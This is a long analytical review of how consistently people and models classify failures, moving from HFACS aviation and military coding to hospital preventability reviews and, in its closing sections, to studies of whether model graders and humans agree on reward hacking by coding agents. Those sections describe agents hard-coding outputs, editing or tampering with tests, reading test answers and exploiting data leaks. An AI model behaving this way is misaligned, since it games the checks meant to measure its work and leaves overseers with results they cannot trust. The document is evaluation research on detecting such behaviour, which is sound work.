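O'Connor followed up with tests that were closer to a real investigation than coding a written summary. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 military officers code information from an interview with someone involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The mean kappa was high, at 0.75, but at least half the officers agreed that a code was causal for only 22.5% of the selected nanocodes.

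These two results are easier to reconcile if the coefficient was free-marginal kappa, as Cohen's review lists it, rather than Fleiss' kappa, as the abstract calls it. For a code that raters either tick or leave blank, a free-marginal kappa of 0.75 corresponds to 87.5% raw agreement. O'Connor's aviators reached about the same raw agreement in 2008, mostly because they left the same codes blank.

A real naval accident also goes to a board, whose members can argue and gather more evidence. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, imitated this by dividing 204 student safety officers into 30 boards of about seven and giving each board the evidence from one of two accidents. Reliability was acceptable for 56.9% of nanocodes. At least half the boards agreed on 91.0% of the codes they had not selected but only 14.6% of the codes they had.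 Discussion may have helped the members of each board agree, but different boards given the same evidence still explained the accident differently.

### The review and the Air Force's objection

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 peer-reviewed papers with reliability figures and concluded that most reported acceptable levels. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS. Only six of the papers set out to test reliability. In the other eight, researchers mostly checked agreement as a quality control before analysing their accidents.

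Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, objected in 2017 that the review had misrepresented the three DoD-HFACS studies by calling them reliable. O'Connor and his co-authors had found acceptable overall agreement but attributed it to agreement on codes that plainly did not apply. Burnham counted those three studies with the two air traffic control studies and concluded that five of the six dedicated studies had found HFACS unreliable. The exception was Li and Harris, which used two raters. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding less serious ground accidents (Classes C and D) in October 2015 because DoD-HFACS was unreliable.

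Shappell replied that "Nanocodes are not HFACS". Organisations write their own nanocodes to suit their operations, and the review had tried to separate agreement on these from agreement on the 19 HFACS categories. Shappell thought it unwise to abandon the whole framework when the Air Force could have cut down the 147 codes.

Burnham is more convincing about the three military studies. Their overall agreement figures were high because most codes on the long list were irrelevant, but a safety officer needs to know which causes were present. Burnham was wrong that no other study had more than ten raters. Olsen and Shorrock had 11, but their result was also poor, which strengthens Burnham's case.

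Shappell's distinction is fair, but it gives the review limited support. If nanocodes are not HFACS, the military studies provide little evidence against HFACS and none for it. The Australian version that Olsen and Shorrock tested is also modified, so by the same reasoning only two of the six dedicated studies tested the original framework. Their results conflict, since Li and Harris's two raters agreed well but Olsen's seven did not.

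The case for HFACS's reliability therefore depended a good deal on Ergai's experiment. Ergai published it in 2016 with five co-authors, including the developers of HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann, who had also designed the training course. The paper concluded that HFACS was reliable. The developers' involvement is a reason to read the coefficients as well as the conclusion, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and many of the detailed results are unflattering to HFACS.

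The alpha for categories was 0.67 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.68), very close to Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative use. When the 59 returning raters repeated the test, it was 0.66. In the first session, nine of the 19 categories fell below the minimum, and only three reached the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. Calling the categories reliable overall is therefore generous, although "unreliable" is too harsh for the ten that met the minimum.

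### Tiers, categories and nanocodes

Burnham and Shappell were partly talking about different levels of detail. The table gives percent agreement for the studies that measured more than one level with the same raters.

| Raters | Tier | Category | Nanocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai: 125 safety professionals | 85% | 69% | Not tested |
| Olsen: 4 air traffic controllers | 65% | 36% | Not tested |
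| Olsen: 3 human factors specialists | 56% | 35% | Not tested |
| Olsen and Shorrock: 11 controllers | No figure | 40% | 20% |

Some of this fall in agreement is inevitable, because raters can agree on the tier without agreeing on the category, but not the other way round. However, alpha also fell in Ergai's study, from 0.79 for tiers to 0.67 for categories. Alpha corrects for the greater chance of agreeing among four tiers than among 19 categories, so the finer distinctions are harder to make consistently.

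At the level of tiers, Shappell's position holds up fairly well for trained raters. A safety office could be reasonably confident in a count of how many causes lay with operators and how many with management, provided investigators had looked for both. But such a count doesn't support very specific action, and high agreement on tiers can mean very little when nearly all events fall in the same one. Cohen had three trained raters classify 878 disruptions, such as interruptions and poor communication, that observers had noted during heart operations. All three agreed on the tier for about 98% of the disruptions they considered codable, but they classified all but one of these as preconditions for unsafe acts.

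Category agreement in the same study is more informative. All three raters chose the same category for 67% of the events on whose tier they agreed, and Fleiss' kappa across all 878 was 0.635. Kappa was 0.642 and 0.680 in two further sets of hospital observations. Before starting, the raters had coded 100 events together and discussed their disagreements on another 50. The three kappas are close to the 0.67 that Li and Harris's pair and Ergai's 125 professionals both reached. Coefficients from different study designs are not strictly comparable, but trained people using the original categories seem to get about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement can be far lower when raters have little training, as in Olsen's study.

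A safety programme can rely on HFACS codes more for some questions than for others. Trained raters can tell a routine violation from an error quite consistently, at least when the file makes the intent clear. They are much less consistent at telling skill-based errors from decision errors. That distinction matters because skill-based errors usually call for practice or better checklists, while decision errors call for better information or judgement. A small year-to-year shift between those two categories could easily come from a change of rater. Ergai's overall figure may also overstate agreement on real caseloads, because every category had the same number of statements (five). If most of an organisation's cases are skill-based and decision errors, its raters will probably agree less often than Ergai's did.

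For nanocodes, the evidence favours Burnham. One investigator's choice of codes does not reliably predict another's, even when both have read the same file, and working in boards did not solve this. The helicopter accident suggests that codes are more trustworthy when a large majority choose them independently, but an organisation rarely has 65 people to code each accident.

Later work on DoD-HFACS has produced similar results. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, trained three instructor pilots and checked their reliability before letting them code 347 reports on the Air Force's most serious accidents. Agreement between the pilots was 72.4% at the end of training, but 53.3% in a random sample of the accidents they went on to code. This type of analysis usually counts only the cases on which all raters match, so it is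 stricter than an average over pairs. Even so, 53.3% is well below the 67% on which Cohen's three hospital raters were unanimous.

The drop in agreement after training suggests that testing raters once is not enough to show they will stay reliable. Each pilot was still fairly self-consistent and repeated between 79% and 93% of their own answers in the later sample, so the pilots seem to have drifted apart more than they became careless. The training round also included a standard set of answers. All three pilots gave the same answer on 72.4% of items, but all three matched the standard on only 67.5%, so on about one item in twenty they agreed on an answer that was wrong by the standard.

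## Do other ways of classifying human failure give more consistent results?

HFACS takes its categories from one theory of error, so those categories could be why its raters disagree. Researchers have tested other schemes on outdoor accidents, surgical deaths and hospital incidents. Raters who have to explain why something went wrong agree about as well as HFACS raters do. The much higher agreement figures come from easier questions. Reviewers who judge whether a death was preventable agree much less.

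### Outdoor accidents and AcciMap

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised AcciMap, a diagram that arranges an accident's causes in levels, from government policy at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. AcciMap has no standard list of causes, so results are hard to combine across accidents. Researchers in Australia have tried to create one for guided outdoor activities such as kayaking and abseiling.

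In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues gave a prototype of the taxonomy to 14 people with risk-management roles in the outdoor sector. Participants read ten one-page incident reports, identified the causes themselves and coded them using 10 broad headings and up to 325 specific codes. They differed widely in how many causes they found. For one incident, the number of specific codes chosen ranged from 7 to 67, though two people with unusual coding habits probably account for much of that range.

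The researchers measured agreement with the within-group index, $r_{wg}$, but only for codes that at least one respondent had chosen for that incident. This prevented codes that everybody left blank from raising the average, as they had for the military version of HFACS. Average agreement was 0.44 for the ten headings and 0.37 for the level below. Both were under the researchers' minimum of 0.45, which corresponds to about 85% of respondents making the same choice. Some disagreements were about the boundaries between codes. When a participant misused equipment, for example, respondents split over whether to code the equipment or the person. Other disagreements were about how far back to look for causes. One respondent coded regulators and government for every incident because the sector had no "enforceable standards".

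Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, made the task easier by giving 11 practitioners a ready-made list of contributing factors from four incident reports, so they only had to classify them. The scheme now had 14 system codes for the people, objects and circumstances involved, and 107 descriptors for what was wrong with them. The practitioners coded the list twice, and the researchers compared the practitioners' answers with those of the scheme's creators.

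| Percent agreement | 14 system codes | 107 descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Same practitioner, two occasions | 83.6% | 74% |
| Between practitioners, first occasion | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Between practitioners, second occasion | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| With the creators, first occasion | 73.9% | 67.6% |
| With the creators, second occasion | 75.3% | 70.8% |

Agreement on the system codes is close to the 69% that Ergai's raters reached on the 19 HFACS categories, and it drops with finer codes, as it does with HFACS. Despite the similar numbers, Ergai and the developers of HFACS called that system reliable, while Goode and colleagues concluded that their own scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability or validity.

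Practitioners must have tended to make mistakes on the same factors, judging by the creators' codes. Suppose that each factor gets one code, every factor is equally hard, and practitioners make their mistakes independently. Two practitioners who each match the creators 73.9% of the time would then agree on at most about 61% of factors (0.739² for shared matches plus 0.261² for shared misses), but they actually agreed on 68.8%. They may often have chosen the same wrong code, in which case part of their agreement was on codes that the creators considered wrong.

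### Surgical deaths and hospital incidents

Medical studies have reported higher agreement. Ey, Kollias and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, looked for non-technical errors in surgical deaths, meaning failures of decision-making, situational awareness, communication and teamwork, or leadership rather than surgical technique. In the second of two pilots, two reviewers coded 430 deaths (432 according to the abstract) from the Australian and New Zealand Audit of Surgical Mortality.

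The reviewers' kappa was 0.89 for whether a death involved a non-technical error, and between 0.79 and 0.92 for the four individual domains. Kappa was 0.69 for overall agreement, which required the reviewers to match on whether there was an error, which domains it belonged to and how many domains were involved.

The pilots included only deaths that the audit had already flagged for an area of concern or an adverse event, and the reviewers read consultant surgeons' summaries instead of the medical records. Reviewers who start from the same account of what went wrong have less to disagree about than investigators who each search a file for causes. The two reviewers had also had similar training, and both had helped develop the tool.

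The categories were also easier to apply, because there were four instead of 19 and none depended on intent. A team that forgets a handover and a team that decides to skip it have both failed at communication, but an HFACS rater would have to classify the first as an error and the second as a violation.

Even with these advantages, 0.69 is about the level of agreement that trained HFACS raters reach. In the first pilot, reviewers agreed less on deaths that involved more than one error. Ey and colleagues give the example of a junior doctor who mistakes necrotising fasciitis, an infection that needs urgent surgery, for ordinary cellulitis and so doesn't call the consultant urgently. One reviewer might record only a failure of awareness, and another might also record a failure of communication.

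For the second pilot, the researchers added a distinction between a primary error and the errors that result from it, along with 50 agreed examples. Overall kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.69. But one of the two reviewers had also changed, and kappa for situational awareness fell from 0.89 to 0.79, so the overall rise is weak evidence that the new instructions helped.

The highest coefficient comes from a study of 300 Australian investigations into serious harm to patients. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025), two researchers classified 20 reports together and another 40 independently. On those 40, kappa was 0.95 for the type of incident, such as a fall or a medication problem, and 0.82 for the more detailed classification of what went wrong in the process. One of the two researchers classified the remaining reports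 alone. The 95% interval for the 0.95 extends to 1.02, above the maximum possible kappa of 1, because the sample was small.

A rater can usually tell that a patient fell without deciding why. Bowditch and colleagues acknowledge that this step needed less interpretation than the later ones. They give no agreement coefficient for their classification of contributing factors, which is the part that resembles HFACS. Five researchers divided the reports, with one researcher coding each, and settled unclear cases at weekly meetings. The study's main finding is that 47% of contributing factors concerned the people involved, more than any other level of the health system. That finding depends on the single-rater coding, and the 0.95 does not measure how reliable that coding was.

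### Was the death preventable?

Judging whether a death was preventable means imagining what would have happened with better care. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine used such judgements to estimate that medical errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* traced the estimate to the original studies and found that they had never formally assessed how reliable their judgements of preventability were.

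*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, measured how consistently doctors judge whether a patient's death was preventable. Fourteen trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, so most deaths had several independent reviews. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable, in line with earlier studies. The reliability of their ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers. KFF Health News reported in *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* that when one doctor blamed a death on error, most of the others who read the same record disagreed.

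This matters for the total because most deaths in the sample got low ratings. When almost every reviewer thinks a patient would have died anyway, one dissenting "definitely preventable" may reflect the reviewer more than the case, and counting it at face value adds a death to the total. The reviewers also estimated each patient's chances under optimal care, and those estimates imply that 6.0% of the patients would have left hospital alive. After adjusting for the variability and skew of the ratings and considering how long the patients were likely to live, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% would have survived at least three months in good cognitive health.

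The fall from 6.0% to 0.5% therefore reflects a stricter definition of which deaths count, as well as the effect of unreliable reviewers. A critic in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, objected to the three-month criterion and suspected that many of the reviewers, working after the large national estimates had caused an outcry, had at least an unconscious wish to show that things were not so bad. The objection to the criterion is reasonable, because an error that kills a patient with two months to live is still fatal, but it doesn't affect the reliability of 0.34. A shared wish to play down errors would make the reviewers' judgments wrong without making the reviewers disagree.

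Later studies have found reliability at least as poor. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* compared two scales for judging preventability, one five-point and one continuous. Reliability was 0.27 for both scales in the British sample, and 0.23 and 0.22 in the American one. Almost all earlier studies of this kind had also found reliability of about 0.2 to 0.3, so changing the scale seems unlikely to help.

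In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 physicians rated 480 deaths on a scale from 0 to 100, with four ratings per death. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, was 0.14 for a single reviewer. The paper reports 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, but the usual formula gives only about 0.39 when the single-reviewer figure is 0.14.

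Some of this weakness comes from rarity, as it does with kappa. Four-fifths of the 1,920 ratings were exactly zero, so there was little variation between cases for the reviewers to agree about. But reviewers also disagreed about the 8.4% of deaths that a two-group statistical model classed as "possibly preventable". For a death in that group, a reviewer had only about a one in four chance of giving a rating above 50, and a one in two chance of giving 25 or less.

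The UK government announced a plan to use such ratings, from reviews of 2,000 cases a year, to rank English hospitals on avoidable deaths. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) argued that the method was unsuitable for this purpose, partly because it is difficult to establish whether any one death was avoidable.

### Reviewers who know the outcome

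Reviewers of a death or injury normally know the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how much this affects their judgment. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the outcome. If the real patient's injury was temporary, the second version made it permanent, and vice versa. They divided the cases at random into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

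The two versions in each pair described the same care, but changing the outcome from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Caplan and colleagues asked for personal judgements of reasonable practice, without a checklist, so their result may not fully apply to schemes with written definitions.

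An agreement study would not detect this bias, because knowing the same outcome pushes every reviewer in the same direction and may even make them agree more. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists judging 48 mishaps agreed more than expected by chance (p < 0.0001) on whether care was appropriate and whether human error was present. If the reports included the outcomes, as mishap reports usually do, some of that agreement could have come from knowing the outcomes. The p-value is also weak evidence of reliability, because with 42 reviewers and 48 cases, even slight agreement would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

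### Language models as coders

Researchers have also used language models to classify accident reports. An early study, *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023), found that ChatGPT's answers about human-factor issues matched safety analysts' answers 61% of the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*, later improved on basic prompting by taking OpenAI's GPT-4o through the HFACS categories step by step. They reported that the model surpassed human experts at inferring certain errors from witness narratives. In a comparison like this, surpassing an expert only means matching the reference labels more often.

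Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, used the same team's labelled collection of private and other general aviation accidents. They tested models on 100 accidents, using ten codes for unsafe acts and their preconditions. An accident could have several codes. They also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the task. They report F1, which has the same formula as positive agreement between the model and the reference. The last column of the table is calculated from their precision and F1 figures.

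| Model | Whole set of codes matched | At least one code matched | Positive agreement | Codes assigned per reference code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 4% | 74% | 42% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 18% | 88% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 55% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 88% | 51% | 2.3 |

GPT-5 mini's results look excellent or very poor depending on the column. It assigned more than twice as many codes as the reference contained, so it almost always matched at least one code but rarely matched the whole set. A model that assigned all ten codes to every accident would score 100% in the second column.

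Requiring a match on all ten codes, by contrast, is too harsh a test. A rater with an independent 84% chance of agreeing with the reference on each code would match all ten only about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). Ahmadi and colleagues describe the task as manageable for human experts, but they give no human score to compare with the models'.

Positive agreement is the fairest of the three measures. The models scored 51% to 59%, which is higher than the 35% to 46% estimated for O'Connor's aviators, who chose from 147 nanocodes, but lower than the roughly 70% estimated for Li and Harris's two raters, who chose from 18 categories. The models had the easiest choice, with only ten codes. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were small, fast models even in 2025, so today's best models may well do better.

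The benefit of training is less clear than the paper suggests. The trained Llama got the whole set of codes right for six more accidents out of 100 than Gemini did. But when every code counts equally, however common it is, the trained model's average F1 was 0.30, while both general models scored 0.37. Training seems to have helped mainly with the common codes.

*Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* (iHuman Lab, 2024) reports much closer agreement in a study of 215 fatal US helicopter accidents. Researchers at Oklahoma State University compared six ways of prompting a model. The best one let the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from dead ends. Its F1 against human experts' labels was above 0.9 overall and close to 0.99 for skill-based errors.

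Lopsided data can't explain the 0.99 for skill-based errors. Decision errors were the most common factor, in just over 100 of the 215 accidents, and skill-based errors were rarer, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about two-thirds at best. But 0.99 is suspiciously high for a category on which Ergai's trained raters had an alpha of only 0.56. The model may have learned the conventions of one set of coders, or the accident reports may have stated the error so plainly that little inference was needed. Having a second human team code the same reports would help to separate these explanations, because that team should also come close to 0.99 if the reports are that plain.

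The model did much worse on communication failures and routine violations. Ergai's human raters had been fairly consistent on routine violations, but the one-line statements they classified made the intent plain. An accident narrative may record only that the pilot flew too low, and iHuman Lab attributes the model's poor results to the need to infer what the narratives leave unstated.

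## Do people and model graders agree on what counts as reward hacking?

Model graders and people mostly agree about whether an agent took a blatant shortcut. They agree less about what kind of shortcut it was, and they often disagree when the task's rules don't settle whether the agent did anything wrong. The human evidence is limited because most studies compare the grader with one person's labels.

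### Planted shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three machine-learning tasks for *BAITBENCH* and planted a shortcut in the data of each. The agent gets a training set and a public test set, and writes code to predict the test answers as accurately as it can. The researchers then score the code on a held-out set, which the agent never sees and where the shortcut is useless. Code that relies on the shortcut does well on the public set and badly on the held-out one.

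In the entity-overlap task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appear in both the training and public test data, so an agent can look up a source's past values instead of predicting new ones. In the near-duplicate task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the no-signal task, the answers are coin flips unrelated to the data, so an honest method can beat 50% accuracy only by luck.

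Two model graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 1,258 runs from seven agents. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872, but agreement varies a lot by task.

| Task | Flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 81.1% | 84.0% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-duplicates | 71.7% | 73.3% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| No signal | 11.7% | 21.0% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

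The graders had an unusual amount of help, since their instructions named the shortcut in each task and the file on each run included its held-out score. On the first two tasks, the median gap in prediction error between the public and held-out sets was 1.005 for the runs they flagged and 0.012 for the rest. Two graders who can both see a gap that large have little reason to disagree. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the match between labels and gaps as a check on coherence, not as independent evidence that the labels are right.

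The shared instructions also settled whether an agent can be hacking without breaking an explicit rule, a question on which careful people could differ. In half the runs, the agent was told to get the lowest error it could and not to use the test answers. Nobody had told it not to look up a source's past values, which it could do without the test answers. A rater who defines hacking as rule-breaking would clear many of these runs, but the graders had instructions to flag them. In the other half, the agent was explicitly warned against entity overlap, duplication and similar leaks. Across all three tasks, the hacking rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it, so most of the hacking would count under either standard.

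In the no-signal task, the graders used the more lenient standard. Agents often broke their instructions by reading the test answers to compare candidate models. Prasad and colleagues told the graders not to count this alone as hacking, as long as the final solution didn't incorporate the leaked answers and scored near chance on the held-out set.

### How much luck is too much?

Prasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa on the no-signal task to the graders' different noise thresholds. The smallest version of the task has only 20 public test rows, and guessing has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of them (70%) right. The agent's instructions are to keep trying ideas and keep whatever raises the score. If it tries ten unrelated models, the chance that at least one reaches 70% is about 45%. Such a run ends with a public score well above its held-out score, even if the agent never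 looked at a test answer.

The graders' instructions cover both deliberate exploitation and "ordinary optimization" that ends up fitting the wrong target, so behavior can count as reward hacking whether or not the agent intended it. The instructions give no number for how large a gap luck could explain, so the grader has to judge that.

The pattern of flags fits this explanation. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 of the 420 no-signal runs and Claude flagged 49, with 41 in common, so positive agreement was only 60%. GPT-5.4 flagged 47 of the 55 runs that only one model flagged. Carelessness would probably have split these more evenly. If luck is the main problem, most of the disagreements should come from the 20-row version, but the paper breaks agreement down only by task, agent and prompt, not by dataset size.

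Both graders also judged agents from their own model families, so Prasad and colleagues tested for favouritism. On the four agents from neither family, GPT-5.4 flagged 4.7 percentage points more runs than Claude did. The difference was 5.6 points on the Claude agents and 2.2 on GPT-5.4's own runs. Compared with the baseline from the four unrelated agents, Claude was 0.8 points more lenient on its own family and GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points more lenient on its own. Neither effect is statistically significant, though the interval for GPT-5.4 only just includes zero. A third grader, GLM-5.2, judged no agents from its own family and flagged 59.5% of all runs, close to the 57.1% average of the other two. Favouritism this small couldn't explain hacking rates above 50%.

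Prasad and colleagues compared the graders with only 31 blind human labels, mostly on difficult runs and especially on runs where the graders disagreed. They don't say how many people did the labeling. After they dropped unclear answers, each grader matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs (76%). Because the sample favored difficult runs, this figure doesn't estimate the graders' general accuracy.

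The two graders agreed with each other on 23 of those 25 runs, and their shared label matched the human's on 18 of the 23. Comparing the graders only with each other would not have revealed the five runs where the human chose the other label. The graders disagreed on only two runs, which is too few to show whose noise threshold was better.

### Clear problems and a faulty test

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read, copy or edit the tests. The tests were sound for 145 problems. For the other nine, which the researchers call ambiguous, the tests either rejected some correct answers or included a case that broke the problem's rules.

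Seven model graders then judged 308 submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code. They saw the problem statement and the final code but not the tests. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution, which contained an adjustable parameter.

This near-perfect record is based on very few hacks. Gabor and colleagues report 12 hacks in the 308 submissions, but their rates for each agent and the graders' error counts both add up to 11. Only four of those were on sound problems, and catching all four is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%.

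A human reviewer also looked mainly at submissions that a grader or another automatic check had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. "No misses" therefore means that the grader missed nothing that another detector had caught. A hack that all of them missed would probably count as a clean run.

On the nine ambiguous problems, most graders missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two submissions. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case. The reviewer counted code written to satisfy that test as a hack because it broke the problem's own specification, but graders that had never seen the test could easily take the same code for an honest mistake. Gabor and colleagues call the case debatable and say they had not anticipated it in their instructions to the graders. GPT-5's false alarms included two equally debatable submissions, in which the agent had solved the problem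 properly and then hard-coded the number of decimal places that the tests expected.

The choice of definition mattered much more than these errors. Claude Code often submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as code that solves small inputs properly but always returns 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. The researchers class these solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since they might be the agent's best effort. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind Claude Code, when heuristic solutions were excluded, and 25.3% when they were included.

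### Hacks that look like bad engineering

Another benchmark, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), defines reward hacking differently. It lists 54 kinds of reward hack, including degenerate implementations (hard-coded values or tangled code that technically works) and padding code with comments to look thorough. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write artificial transcripts of coding sessions, some with a hack and some without. Three software engineers independently judged each transcript, and the researchers discarded those the engineers rejected. The final set has 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 without.

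Model graders did poorly on these transcripts. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score, averaged over the hacked and benign classes, with 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several in a batch. A grader that labeled every transcript benign would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a benign transcript but missed many hacks, even though it had written the transcripts.

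Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each grader to find out why. Graders often dismissed degenerate solutions as engineering deficiencies, even after the researchers gave them more pointed instructions. Graders also cleared runs because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had admitted that its code was inefficient.

Deferring to the user is clearly wrong when the user has failed to notice the hack. The other two excuses are more defensible, since bad code can be an honest error and an agent that admits a weakness is hiding less than one that doesn't. The engineers had the full list of 54 kinds of reward hacking, while the graders had only a general definition. Some of the disagreement between people and models may therefore come from their different instructions.

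The engineers agreed on whether a transcript contained a hack with a kappa of 0.776. The three best model graders had a kappa of 0.812 with each other, and repeated runs of the same model averaged 0.795. The graders were about as consistent as the engineers, but they missed many of the hacks that the engineers confirmed.

### Attempts that fail

An agent that deletes a failing test but still fails the remaining ones has tried to cheat without gaining anything. This is not reward hacking under a definition that requires a high score, but someone who wants to know what the agent is inclined to do would count it.

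*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using two labels. The first marks any run whose final files show a shortcut, such as tampered tests or hard-coded outputs. The second also requires that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. The paper applies both labels to 173,561 short coding runs by a small model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 judged most of the runs, and a fixed rule cleared the rest.

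The choice between the two labels had a large effect on automatic detectors trained on them. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a shortcut higher than an honest run on the same problem; guessing would do this 50% of the time. When agents could edit the tests, detectors trained to flag all attempts scored the shortcut higher 96% to 99.8% of the time. For detectors trained to flag only successful exploits, whose training labels put failed cheats in the same class as honest runs, the range was 13% to 65%, so some rated most attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work.

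Other studies define reward hacking differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts the act whatever its result, partly because the rules given to its agents forbid actions, such as changing a test, rather than outcomes. Reading the test files doesn't count. The study separately records whether each hacked solution was correct anyway, so readers can recount by outcome. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates attempts, exploits and successful exploits into three tiers.

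Separate labels make the definition clearer but give raters another boundary to disagree about. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), three model reviewers deciding whether to flag or clear a submission had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 in one setting and 0.76 in another. With four labels, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.63. The paper attributes the lower agreement to difficulty separating honest from uncertain submissions and hacks from attempted hacks.

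### Agreement on the kind of behaviour

Jiang and colleagues had one non-author audit 305 of their runs without seeing the grader's labels. This annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision. The sample covered each of the grader's categories, so about 54% of its runs were labelled as shortcuts, compared with 20% of the test set it came from. The annotator agreed with the final labels on whether there was a shortcut in 97.0% of runs (a kappa of 0.94), but on the exact category in only 78.5%.

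The annotator and the grader disagreed in nine cases about whether there was a shortcut. In two, the grader had flagged code that always printed the same output, but that output was correct for every input. Five involved edits that broke the test file or changed its expected answers, which the annotator did not consider shortcuts. An agent can break a test file by accident, so some of these five disagreements may depend on whether the agent meant to. The other two were borderline cases of code that handled a visible test input as a special case.

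When raters disagreed about category, they mostly chose similar ones, such as hard-coding an answer and special-casing an input. They still agreed that the agent cheated, so the 78.5% matters less for an overall hacking rate than for a breakdown by type.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, measured the same fall in agreement for ordinary behaviour. Their scheme has 10 broad actions, such as planning or executing, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer codes. People and models assigned these codes to quotes from agent transcripts. The table gives kappa at each level. The last column covers two separate samples of ten transcripts each.

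| Level | Two people, 90 quotes | A person and a model, 36 quotes | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 and 0.84 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 and 0.76 |
| 120 finer codes | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 and 0.68 |

As the codes get finer, agreement between people falls much faster than it did between HFACS tiers and categories. Agreement between models falls far less. On the finest codes, three models from different companies reached a kappa of about 0.65 with each other, while no model got above 0.33 with a person. Part of the difference arises because the first sample included only passages that all three models had picked out. The models may also interpret passages in similar ways that people don't share. Either way, a high kappa between models on fine-grained labels is poor evidence that a person would choose the same labels.

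Raters can agree poorly even on broad categories when they must also find the behaviour. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the model GPT-OSS-120B to label 947,383 agent steps with the same ten actions. One person checked its labels on 56 steps from eight randomly chosen transcripts. Kappa between the person and the model was 0.30 pooled over all categories. It was 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.11 for interacting with the outside world and −0.16 for evaluating results. The person marked 13 steps as using memory, and the model marked none.

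The figures for single categories are very rough because there were so few steps, but the pooled 0.30 is far below the 0.66 to 0.79 that Gao and colleagues found between a person and a model at the same level. GPT-OSS-120B is probably a weaker rater than the models they used. The task was also harder, because the person and the model each chose which passages to label, whereas Gao and colleagues compared labels on the same quotes.

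### Few transcripts have a second human label

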